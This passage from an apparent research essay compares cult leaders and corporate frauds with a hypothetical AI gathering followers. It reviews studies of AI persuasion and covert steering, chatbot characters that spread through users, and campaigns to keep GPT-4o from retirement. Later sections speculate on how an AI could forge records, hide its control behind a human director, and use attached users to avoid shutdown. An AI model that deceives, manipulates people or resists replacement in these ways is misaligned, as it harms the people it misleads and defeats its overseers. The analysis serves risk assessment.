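The main exception is Hong Xiuquan, a village schoolteacher in southern China who repeatedly failed the imperial civil service examinations. After he fell ill, had visions and read a Christian pamphlet, he came to believe he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers rose against the Qing dynasty in 1851, captured Nanjing in 1853 and made it the capital of the Taiping Heavenly Kingdom. The kingdom ruled tens of millions of people at its height and lasted until 1864. Historians commonly estimate that the war killed 20 million people or more.

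Hong's friend Feng Yunshan built much of the movement in the hills of Guangxi province while Hong was elsewhere. Many early members were Hakka, a minority in violent conflict with their neighbours over land, and whole families joined together for protection as well as salvation. Bandits roamed the region, and the dynasty, which had recently lost a war to Britain, was too weak to protect people there. A sect that could fight therefore had something to offer those who cared little for its theology. Jones and Asahara, by contrast, recruited in rich, orderly states whose police could arrest them.

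The Taiping also had an army, with strict discipline and a common treasury. Hong's charisma may explain why the first few thousand followed him, but most of the rest came under his rule through conquest, and few of the peasants around Nanjing had a choice.

Hong even lost his monopoly on interpretation. In 1848 Yang Xiuqing, a former charcoal burner, began falling into trances and speaking as God the Father, and Hong accepted the voice as genuine. Yang became the kingdom's chief administrator and commander. Hong claimed to be the younger brother of Jesus, so Yang could give him orders when speaking as God, and in 1853 he used this authority to sentence Hong to a beating. Three years later a rival general killed Yang and thousands of his followers, probably with Hong's approval. Another leading general soon left with a large part of the army, and the kingdom never fully recovered.

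### Succession and the leader's time

A charismatic leader's authority belongs to him personally, so his death leaves followers with nobody they are bound to obey. Weber thought this matters most to the leader's staff, because their positions and incomes depend on the movement's survival. Followers may look for a successor who shows the right signs, as Tibetan monks do for a new Dalai Lama, or consult an oracle. The leader may name a successor, or the staff may choose one. Followers may also decide that charisma runs in the leader's family, or that a ritual can pass it on to whoever holds the office. Each of these methods moves the basis of authority away from personal devotion and towards custom or rules, a process Weber called the routinisation of charisma.

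Almost all the well-known founders of the 1960s and 1970s have died, and Barker finds that another charismatic leader only occasionally replaced them. Their movements usually became more predictable and more accountable. Hong died in June 1864 and left the throne to his teenage son. Nanjing fell within weeks, but the Qing armies were about to take it anyway. The Mahdi of Sudan, a religious leader who captured Khartoum in January 1885, is a better test of whether a leader's state can survive his death. He died that June. His state survived the loss of his charisma because it was already established, and his successor, the Khalifa, governed it for another 13 years, increasingly through an army and a bureaucracy.

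A leader's limited time constrains him long before his death does. If Asahara had spent 60 hours a week in private conversation with his followers, each of Aum's 10,000 members in Japan would have had about 19 minutes a year with him, or each of the 1,100 renunciates just under three hours. Books and sermons reach more people, but a leader can't tell when someone reading his book has begun to doubt.

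The leader therefore has to delegate, and the delegates gain power of their own. Rajneesh kept a vow of public silence for three and a half years, including most of the campaign for Wasco County, while Sheela ran the commune. She and several other leaders left abruptly in September 1985 as evidence of their crimes mounted, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia. Rajneesh then denounced her and said he had known nothing. Whether or not that was true, Sheela could do a great deal in his name.

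### Which limits are peculiar to a human leader

An AI has no natural lifespan and can hold thousands of conversations at once. If a movement formed around one, it could give every member hours of attention each day and respond to each person's doubts as they arose. It would not need a Yang or a Sheela to pass on its words, although it would still need people for physical work such as driving buses. It could also face a different succession problem, because a developer can replace a model at any time and followers devoted to the old version might not accept the new one.

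It is harder to say whether an AI's yield would also be as low as 4%. Most of the thousand people Barker studied already had lives they preferred to the one the church offered, and that has nothing to do with the recruiter being human. But the church's recruiters had only about a weekend with most of them. Nobody kept talking to each guest for two years after they went home, so the cult studies cannot show how much that would have raised the yield.

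Outsiders would probably resist an AI's movement at least as strongly as they resisted Sheela's. Her plan alarmed the county because thousands of new voters suddenly arrived, which would have been alarming no matter who had sent for them. A movement that asked less of its members could grow larger and attract less notice, but its members would probably do less for it.

An AI that spoke to each follower privately could keep doubters apart more thoroughly than any commune, but it would also isolate believers from each other. Jones's followers sang, ate and travelled together, and each could see that hundreds of others were ready to act. People who had only ever talked to an AI would have to trust its claim that others were ready.

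## Studies of corporate fraudsters

Bernard Madoff only needed his clients to leave their money with him, which is less than the cult leaders Jim Jones and Asahara Shōkō needed from their followers, who had to rearrange their whole lives. But outsiders can check a fraudster's records.

### What a large fraud needs

Many of the famous corporate frauds grew inside a real business, where a visitor would have seen people at work. Madoff ran a genuine stockbroking firm in New York alongside his fraud. Wirecard, a German payments company, processed real card payments in Europe, and customers traded on FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Theranos, a Californian blood-testing start-up, had a laboratory that sent results to patients.

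Few investors can audit a company themselves, so they rely on others they assume have done so. Madoff had credibility because he had chaired the Nasdaq stock market. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, filled her board with former statesmen such as Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, who knew little about blood tests. This kind of borrowed reputation resembles legitimacy but is narrower, since clients believe only that the firm is sound.

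The fraudster also has to control the records outsiders see, and usually needs a few accomplices to produce them. Madoff's lieutenant, Frank DiPascali, testified that staff once cooled freshly printed ledgers in a refrigerator and tossed them around so that auditors would think they were old.

Finally, the fraudster needs new money. Suppose clients entrust $100 million to a man who reports gains of 10% a year but earns nothing. If they withdraw the gains, he pays out $10 million a year and has nothing left after ten years. If they leave the gains in place, he pays out nothing, but after ten years their statements show about $259 million and he has at most $100 million. Companies that invent profits have a similar problem when the real business loses money. Wirecard used up €1.1 billion, according to the insolvency administrator's figures in Vindobona's *Wirecard Scandal* (2025).

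### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who first exposed frauds at large American companies. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, kept those against companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed suits that looked frivolous. For each of the 216 remaining cases, they searched about 800 news articles. Nearly all such suits settle before a verdict, so these are alleged frauds.

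In about a third of the cases, the company itself disclosed the problem, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. The economists divided up the rest as follows:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases the company did not disclose itself |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
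| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets | 7% |

Employees may have exposed a larger share of the frauds than Dyck and colleagues found. They credited a newspaper with exposing a fraud only if its story cited no source, not even an anonymous one, but they could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off the reporter.

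Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, even though they usually suffered for it. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Financial rewards make employees more likely to speak up. An American law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where companies bill the government heavily, and 14% in other industries. Auditors also had little incentive to expose fraud. Half of those who exposed a client lost the account that year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way.

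The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, studies a much wider range of frauds. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), fraud examiners described the largest case of fraud against an employer that they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The report covers 2,402 of these cases, from 143 countries and territories. Most were fairly small thefts, with a median loss of $104,000. Only 6% involved false financial statements, the offence closest to Madoff's or Wirecard's.

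Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Employees provided 55% of those tips, and so exposed roughly 24% of all the frauds, while customers and suppliers provided almost a third of the tips. The median fraud lasted 12 months, but frauds involving false financial statements lasted 24. High rank helped in fraud, as it did in coups. Owners and executives committed fraud for a median of 23 months and took $475,000, compared with 8 months and $50,000 for ordinary employees.

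ACFE found that frauds lasted a median of 12 months whether they were committed by one person, two people, or three or more, even though each additional accomplice could have talked. The median loss rose from $55,000 for one person to $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. Accomplices may well make a leak more likely but also help one another get around controls, so that the two effects cancel out. People may also recruit accomplices mainly for frauds that would otherwise be discovered quickly.

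### How much fraud stays hidden

All of these figures come from detected frauds. The same three economists used the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds went undetected.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies when the fraud at its client Enron came to light in late 2001. Its clients soon had to find new auditors, who were afraid of missing another Enron, and journalists and short sellers were looking for the next scandal among these companies. The economists looked at 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, and counted the frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

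Suppose that investigators catch 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of other companies committing fraud. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, then ordinary scrutiny catches one fraud in three. From the real data, the economists estimated that it catches 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. Including undiscovered cases, they estimated that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

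The assumption that the two groups were equally honest looks reasonable. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients did no worse than other companies on statistical measures of suspicious accounting, and in 2004–2006, once the extra scrutiny had faded, investigators caught both groups about equally often. The assumption that every fraud was discovered is less plausible, and any missed frauds would put the true detection rate below 33%.

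The detection rate may also be higher than one in three. The best estimate relies largely on 168 corrections to published accounts, compared with only 21 frauds that auditors uncovered. Some of those corrections may not involve fraud, because a nervous new auditor might insist on correcting an honest judgement that his predecessor had accepted. One in three is therefore a rough figure, but it would have to be far too low for most frauds to come to light.

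### Four large frauds compared

The Madoff, Theranos, Wirecard and FTX frauds are useful to study because trials have produced detailed accounts of how each worked. They are not typical even of detected frauds, since all four grew huge and lasted longer than the median.

| | Madoff | Theranos | Wirecard | FTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew | A small group of office staff | Holmes and the company's president; some laboratory staff knew the tests were unreliable | Disputed; the head of a Dubai subsidiary has confessed | Founder Sam Bankman-Fried and three senior colleagues |
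| Who vouched | Investment funds that sent him clients; a tiny audit firm | Famous directors and investors; the pharmacy chain Walgreens | The auditor EY; in effect, Germany's financial regulator | Well-known investment firms and celebrities |
| What was false | Trades and client statements | Claims about the device; reports with drug companies' logos added | Revenue in Asia and €1.9 billion in bank balances | Balance sheets and assurances that customers' money was safe |
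| How long | At least 16 years | About 5 years | About 5 years, according to prosecutors | About 3 years |
| What ended it | Withdrawals he could not pay | Employees, a reporter and an inspection | Banks that disowned the documents | A leak, then a run by customers |

Courts have convicted Madoff, Holmes and Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried stole $8 billion, according to Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026). In June 2026 an appeals court upheld his conviction and 25-year sentence. The court found that he had reassured customers while he moved billions of dollars for his own use and falsified records to hide it, according to AP (2026).

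Prosecutors accuse Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, of booking invented revenue through partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Braun says the business was real and that a group around the sales chief, Jan Marsalek, diverted the profits without his knowledge. In September 2026 the presiding judge said the court had found no sign that the business existed or that profits were diverted, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbetrug*. Marsalek fled to Russia, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard trial shows the risks of slow legal process* (2026). The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings, according to LKZ's *Wirecard* (2026).

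### Accomplices kept quiet, and other employees talked

The employees who spoke out about Theranos had seen the problem without joining the fraud. Tyler Shultz, a grandson of the director George Shultz, and his colleague Erika Cheung had both worked with the company's devices and distrusted the results. They and a former laboratory director spoke to John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*, who published his first article about the company in October 2015. Cheung also wrote to the government agency that inspects laboratories.

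Pav Gill, a company lawyer in Singapore, was the Wirecard whistleblower. His documents helped the *Financial Times* report on suspicious accounts there in early 2019, but the company survived for well over a year afterwards. Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against the journalists. A tip may therefore achieve little while powerful people still trust the accused.

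The accomplices were much more discreet. Madoff's office staff helped produce false statements for decades, and none reported him. He confessed to his two sons, who worked in the genuine part of the firm and said they had known nothing. Their lawyer alerted the authorities, and agents arrested Madoff the next day. Bankman-Fried's three senior colleagues pleaded guilty and testified against him, but only after FTX had collapsed. At Wirecard, Oliver Bellenhaus, the head of the Dubai subsidiary, likewise became the main prosecution witness only after the money turned out to be missing.

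This fits ACFE's finding that frauds with more perpetrators are not detected sooner. An accomplice who reports the fraud gives up his income and admits to a crime, as Aum's members did if they left after the first killing. Once the fraud has collapsed, he has much less to lose by talking, and prosecutors can offer him a lighter sentence. The greater danger to a fraudster is an honest employee who notices something odd. The four cases therefore support the claim that employees expose fraud, but offer little evidence that accomplices do.

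### Physical facts and requests for cash

In 2006, SEC investigators asked Madoff for his account number at the clearing house where his clients' shares should have been, and he gave it to them. One call to the clearing house would have revealed that the shares did not exist, and Madoff later told the SEC's inspector general that he had expected to be caught. But the investigators did not follow up. His fraud lasted until the financial crisis of 2008, when clients asked for about $7 billion back and he had only a few hundred million left.

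Wirecard's auditor, EY, relied for years on letters confirming that a trustee in Singapore held large sums for the company. A Singapore court later found that the letters from 2016 to 2018 were false. According to FinTelegram, it sentenced the trustee firm's director to ten years in prison in January 2026. By 2020 the money was supposedly in the Philippines. That year EY asked Wirecard to prove that it could use the money by transferring several hundred million euros to Germany, but the transfer never arrived. Two Philippine banks then told EY that the documents bearing their names were forgeries, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

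A patient or doctor could check a Theranos blood test by sending a second sample to another laboratory and comparing the results. After inspectors found serious problems, Theranos voided two years of results from its own device.

FTX's customers exposed its shortfall by trying to withdraw their money, without needing to prove a forgery. In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported, from a leaked document, that Bankman-Fried's trading firm held much of its wealth in a token that FTX had created. A rival exchange then announced that it would sell its holdings of the token. Over three days, customers tried to withdraw about $6 billion, which FTX did not have.

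In each case, the deception failed once somebody obtained evidence that the fraudster did not control. The forgeries lasted, though they were not especially good, because the people who could have checked them either did not or asked the fraudster's own associates. A strong reputation makes checks even less likely, since every investor can assume that someone more careful has already looked.

Detected frauds may make such tests look more reliable than they are, because a fraudster who covers the shortfall before anyone asks for the money never appears in the record. White, who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, reports that Bankman-Fried argued in his appeal that FTX had been solvent throughout. The court rejected the appeal, and customers had been unable to withdraw their money. But the bankruptcy estate later recovered enough to promise most customers more than their accounts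 had been worth in November 2022. If prices had recovered before the run, FTX might have paid everyone who asked, and the public might never have learned what had happened to customers' deposits.

### If one agent produced every document

An AI would not need DiPascali's staff or a trustee in Singapore to invent records. It could generate years of mutually consistent statements, invoices and emails, and answer enquiries while posing as the bank, the trustee and the customer. This assumes that the copies playing those parts would not betray one another, which experiments would have to test.

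An AI would also lack the spending habits and personal money troubles that give people away, such as buying a yacht or paying for a divorce. ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign, and 39% lived beyond their means. Examiners noted these signs after they knew who was guilty, so the figures probably exaggerate how useful the signs are for detecting fraud.

Replacing a fraudster's accomplices with AI would probably change less than replacing everyone else in the company. The four cases suggest that accomplices seldom talk in time to stop a fraud. In ACFE's data, employees' tips exposed about 24% of frauds, and internal audits and management reviews exposed another 28%. A company with no honest people inside it would therefore lose the checks that exposed about half of these frauds, though outsiders would presumably catch some of them later. An AI that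 falsified records inside an ordinary company would still have human colleagues who might notice.

An AI could invent counterparties, but they could not put real money in an account at a real bank. An auditor who looks up the bank's telephone number independently will reach the bank rather than the AI. To deceive that auditor, the AI would have to break into the bank's systems or corrupt an employee, and either would be a further crime that others could discover. The AI would also need a person or company to open its accounts, unless the law allowed it to hold money in its own name. If convincing forgeries became easy to make, auditors would have more reason to stop accepting documents and check directly with the source, perhaps using AI to make the calls.

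These checks are good at finding missing money, because that is what most of the fraudsters in the record had to hide. An AI might instead hide who was in control. Suppose it ran a profitable company through a human director who signed whatever it sent him. The company could pay every bill, its bank balance would be real, and a request for cash would reveal nothing. An investigator would have to ask the director to explain his decisions, and he could choose to reveal that the AI had made them.

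## Experiments and observed cases of AI winning human followers

A director who signs whatever an AI sends him could expose it at any time, so the AI would need him to keep cooperating even after it became dangerous for him to do so. One good conversation can change someone's opinion and may get him to do something costly, such as giving money away, but lasting obedience goes much further. Jim Jones's followers moved to Guyana for him, and many of them obeyed him until they died.

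Researchers have often tested whether AI can change people's opinions, and sometimes whether it can get them to act, but not whether it can make them obey for months or years. The best evidence on long-term obedience therefore comes from how people have treated ordinary chatbots.

### Changing an opinion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled persuaders who had strong reasons to try. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

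The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still changed opinions more than the debaters or any other group did.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
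| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Their results did not improve by a statistically significant amount. None of the 275 people in the first two studies matched the AI's average of 13.9 points, and the best reached an estimated 9.9.

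Speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how much opinions changed. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners were making things up.

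Charisma in Weber's sense, a belief in someone's exceptional personal qualities, can hardly explain the result, because the participants did not know who or what they were talking to. The format also suited AI. Canvassers usually work face to face, and many people would listen more closely to a friend or their doctor than to a stranger's text messages.

### Whether the effect lasts and whether anyone listens

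In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants for their opinions again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who replied, AI's effect had shrunk by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

An AI that talked to people every day might be able to renew its influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a covert version of this idea on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

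Eight weeks of covert argument by the chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The gap was smaller in standard deviations, but the open conversation's effect was still about ten times as large (0.36 against 0.034). The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open debate. The covert chatbot may also have had few chances to argue its case, since people presumably ask chatbots about recipes and work more often than about economic policy.

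Hidden influence looks stronger when people ask for advice on the choice the AI is trying to change. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted an AI about financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the AI advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones, and at least three-quarters of the people they misled still called them helpful.

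Political campaigns have found it harder to get people's attention. Some used AI agents to text voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that such agents can hold thousands of conversations a day. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

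Tadepalli also argues that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the election results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats outperformed the polls in key races. This is weaker evidence, because it concerns advertisements rather than conversations, and many other things can affect an election.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for Forethought, Linch (2026) also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. Linch guesses that AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional in its skill at persuasion, broadly defined to include deception and building relationships.

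One field test did find a large effect. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users and lied freely, for example by posing as a rape victim. But people who post on that forum have asked for an argument, unlike the campaigns' voters.

### Learning that the speaker is an AI

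Warning people that a chatbot intends to persuade them protects them better than only labeling it as an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested both measures on 60 British policy issues on which AI had been persuasive in earlier research. The label had only a small effect, while the warning reduced the chatbot's influence on every issue by an estimated 2 points or more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short lesson before the conversation also gave some protection.

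*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, found no clear effect from telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief still fell by about 9 points. But the estimate was imprecise, and the warning could have reduced the AI's influence by as much as 6 points, so warnings may matter for conspiracy beliefs too.

People may trust an argument more if they think an AI produced it. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) describes research in which participants were more open to opposing views when they believed the arguments came from AI, which they considered more objective. An AI would therefore not need to pass as human to be persuasive. It would have more reason to hide what it wanted than to hide that it was an AI, but hiding its goals becomes difficult once it asks people to follow it.

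### From opinions to acts

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought, because people often agree with a cause but do nothing for it. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models spent about seven minutes talking to participants about one of eight real petitions. To sign, a participant had to go to another website and enter a name and email address.

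The conversation raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about something else. It had less effect on harder requests. In the first experiment, participants gave only about 8 pence more to the group behind the petition. They made 2.3 more clicks when they could raise money for it by clicking a screen up to 100 times.

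The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Filling the conversation with facts was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign, though it still increased signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who did not yet support the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If the same is true of larger requests, an AI's ability to produce facts quickly would not help it much in recruiting followers, and it would do better to look for people who already support its cause.

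An AI raised more money than professional canvassers in the last of four studies by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. The researchers gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Most of them first talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who had a control conversation, those who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

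These were pennies that participants had only just received. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave them another £1, and neither the AI's conversation nor the canvassers' had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

An AI arguing for falsehoods also changed people's beliefs more than their actions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans. Arguing for the theory substantially raised belief in it but barely affected what participants wrote in mock social media posts, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Someone who believes an AI in private, but does not repeat its message and drops the belief when corrected, is a weak follower.

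Practical advice may influence behaviour more easily than political argument. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them up to five minutes to discuss inflation and their own finances with an AI, which generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but hardly changed their understanding of economics. They seem to have accepted the AI's advice on trust, much as people accept an accountant's.

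In all of these experiments, the AI asked for something safe. Nobody risked a job, a friendship or a prison sentence by doing it.

### Users who spread chatbot characters

In 2025, some people began to do much more than that for characters played by ChatGPT, without any researcher asking them to. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She searched by hand, partly in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work. She recorded 115 cases and guessed there were between 2,000 and tens of thousands in all.

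In a typical case, a user "awakened" his chatbot, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, in April 2025. The chatbot then spoke as a character with its own name and wrote at length about spirals, recursion and its own consciousness. In May the user introduced the character on Reddit, where he began posting its manifestos and stopped posting about his earlier interests. Lopez calls the quasi-religious ideas in these texts "spiralism".

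Many users then started projects to help the characters spread or survive. They published "seeds", which are prompts that get other chatbots to produce similar characters, and "spores", which are files for recreating a particular character later or on another company's model. Some founded forums or campaigned for AI rights. Others copied messages back and forth so that two chatbots could talk. In one such conversation, the chatbots switched to an encoding that their users presumably could not read, and the users kept passing the messages. This is perhaps the closest thing to obedience that Lopez reports. She decoded the text and found that it endorsed non-violence and the preservation of life.

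Lopez found almost no such cases from before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, soon after an update to GPT-4o. The users she found often had a history of psychedelic or heavy cannabis use, mental illness or neurodivergence, or an interest in mysticism. But she searched for accounts that fitted the pattern and she had no comparison group, so her findings cannot show how much these traits raise the risk.

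The users recruited others and often believed they were early members of something important, which sounds like a cult. Lopez considers three readings: the characters might be friends with fairly human wishes, parasites that spread while harming their users, or the first step of a deliberate AI takeover. She speaks of a "cult-following" only under the third. She thinks it most likely that the behaviour is mostly parasitic but unplanned, and she is unsure whether the characters share an ideology or only the same themes. Some characters wrote plans to replace human civilisation, which she found very silly.

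The ties were also weaker than in the cults that sociologists have studied. According to Lopez, users most often recovered after the chatbot told them a lie that was too blatant. A human movement can survive a failed prophecy because the leader can explain the failure away and other members can repeat the explanation. Many of the users Lopez described knew other believers only online, and the people they lived with could still contradict the chatbot.

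A more sceptical reading is that people and old texts supplied the content and no AI directed anything. A language model learns from human writing, which includes plenty of mysticism and stories about machines becoming conscious, and it tends to match its user's style. Lopez noticed that characters hostile to spiralism seemed to mirror their users' views. One reader of her post objected to the comparison with parasites. He argued that if users believed the characters were suffering minds, posting texts for them was misguided altruism.

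Lopez's main evidence against this reading is that people with very different interests arrived at the same themes, and that some were upset to find others had "stolen" their insights. But nearly all of them were using the same model, and separate copies of it could produce similar writing without any shared aim. Forums would then preserve whatever people liked to repost.

The sceptical reading is more plausible but only partly reassuring, because it means that some people will work for an AI character that has no strategy, and such people might be useful to an AI that has one.

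### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the old model. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within about a day. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) collected 150 posts in Japanese and English from 8 and 9 August, in which users often described the model as a trusted partner or a boyfriend. Posts about emotional attachment had already been rising on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT since soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024.

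*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Lai argues that losing the choice between models turned private grievances into a collective protest. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, the posts came from only 381 accounts over nine days, so they show the feelings of committed protesters rather than those of most users.

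On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Organisers launched a second campaign, and their *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) accused the company of a "calculated breach of trust". This time OpenAI went ahead. It said that only 0.1% of usage still involved the model, according to *AI model shutdowns prompt emotional responses and user protests*.

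Lopez suspects that the first campaign to save GPT-4o did not succeed entirely by luck, and warns that future models will know such a campaign can work. There is no good evidence that GPT-4o organised it. Customers can win such a campaign on their own, as Coca-Cola's did in 1985 when they made the company bring back its old recipe. But some users called GPT-4o a boyfriend, and a model, unlike a drink, can talk to the people who want to save it.

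An AI trying to avoid retirement could benefit from such attachment without giving any orders. But the protesters were defending one version of a product against its replacement, and several complained that GPT-5 was colder. So when a developer replaces a model, few of the old model's followers may transfer their loyalty to the new one.

### How AI compares with human recruiters

Human recruiters have so far converted a larger share of the people they reach. Fewer than 4% of the Unification Church's workshop guests were still members two years later. Lopez puts ChatGPT's users at 190 million a day in 2025, so even 20,000 cases of spiralism would be about one user in 9,500. The comparison is partly unfair to AI because the guests had agreed to spend days with church members who were trying hard to recruit them. Most ChatGPT users just wanted help with something, and as far as anyone knows,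 no AI was trying to recruit them.

AI is cheaper than human canvassers, though the cost of finding an audience reduces the saving. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation, far more than the £1 each participant could donate. An AI's side of the same conversation costs very little. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) also counted the cost of getting people to take part. It estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaign methods, which are easier to expand.

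Retention is the hardest to compare. AI's effect on opinions mostly disappeared within ten months, but each participant had discussed the issue for only 15 minutes, while a church sees its members every day. Spiralism lasted longer without any organised effort, though Lopez saw interest fall noticeably in August 2025, when many users lost access to GPT-4o.

No study has tested whether an AI could lead someone through a series of growing demands, as Asahara did with his followers in Aum Shinrikyo. Studies also haven't tested whether people would keep an AI's secret from their employer, stay loyal to it after their families objected, or trust other followers they knew only through the AI. The most informative experiment would have an AI spend a year trying to make people dependent on it and then ask them to break the law, but an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve it.

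Average effects are also a poor guide to whether a plan that needs only a few people would work. If one user in 10,000 would do whatever a chatbot asked, that would be too few to win an election, but it would still be 100 people in every million. Most of them would be of little use to an AI, which would need one who happened to be an army officer, a data-centre technician or a head of government, or else a way to win over a particular person who held such a job.

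## Law, trials and surveys on AI holding money and office

An AI that could hold an important job would not need to win over the person who has it. The job would give it what Weber called legitimacy on legal grounds. It could also own the money it spent and openly employ the people it needed.

Ordinary law treats human beings and organisations such as companies as legal persons, which can own property, sign contracts and sue in their own names. Courts treat an AI system as property. Whatever it earns belongs to someone else, and the deals it makes generally bind whoever put it to work.

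### Laws that rule out AI personhood

Idaho passed a law denying AI legal personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, algorithms, software and any type of machine from the legal meaning of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Its sponsors were already thinking about AI holding office. A press release, Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), mentions machines that companies had appointed as chief executives. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but it stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

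*Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) forbids courts, legislators and other public bodies with rule-making power from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, weather, plants or bodies of water. Lawmakers in three other states copied the list. Those in Washington did so after voters in one city had given a river legal rights, so AI was not always the main concern.

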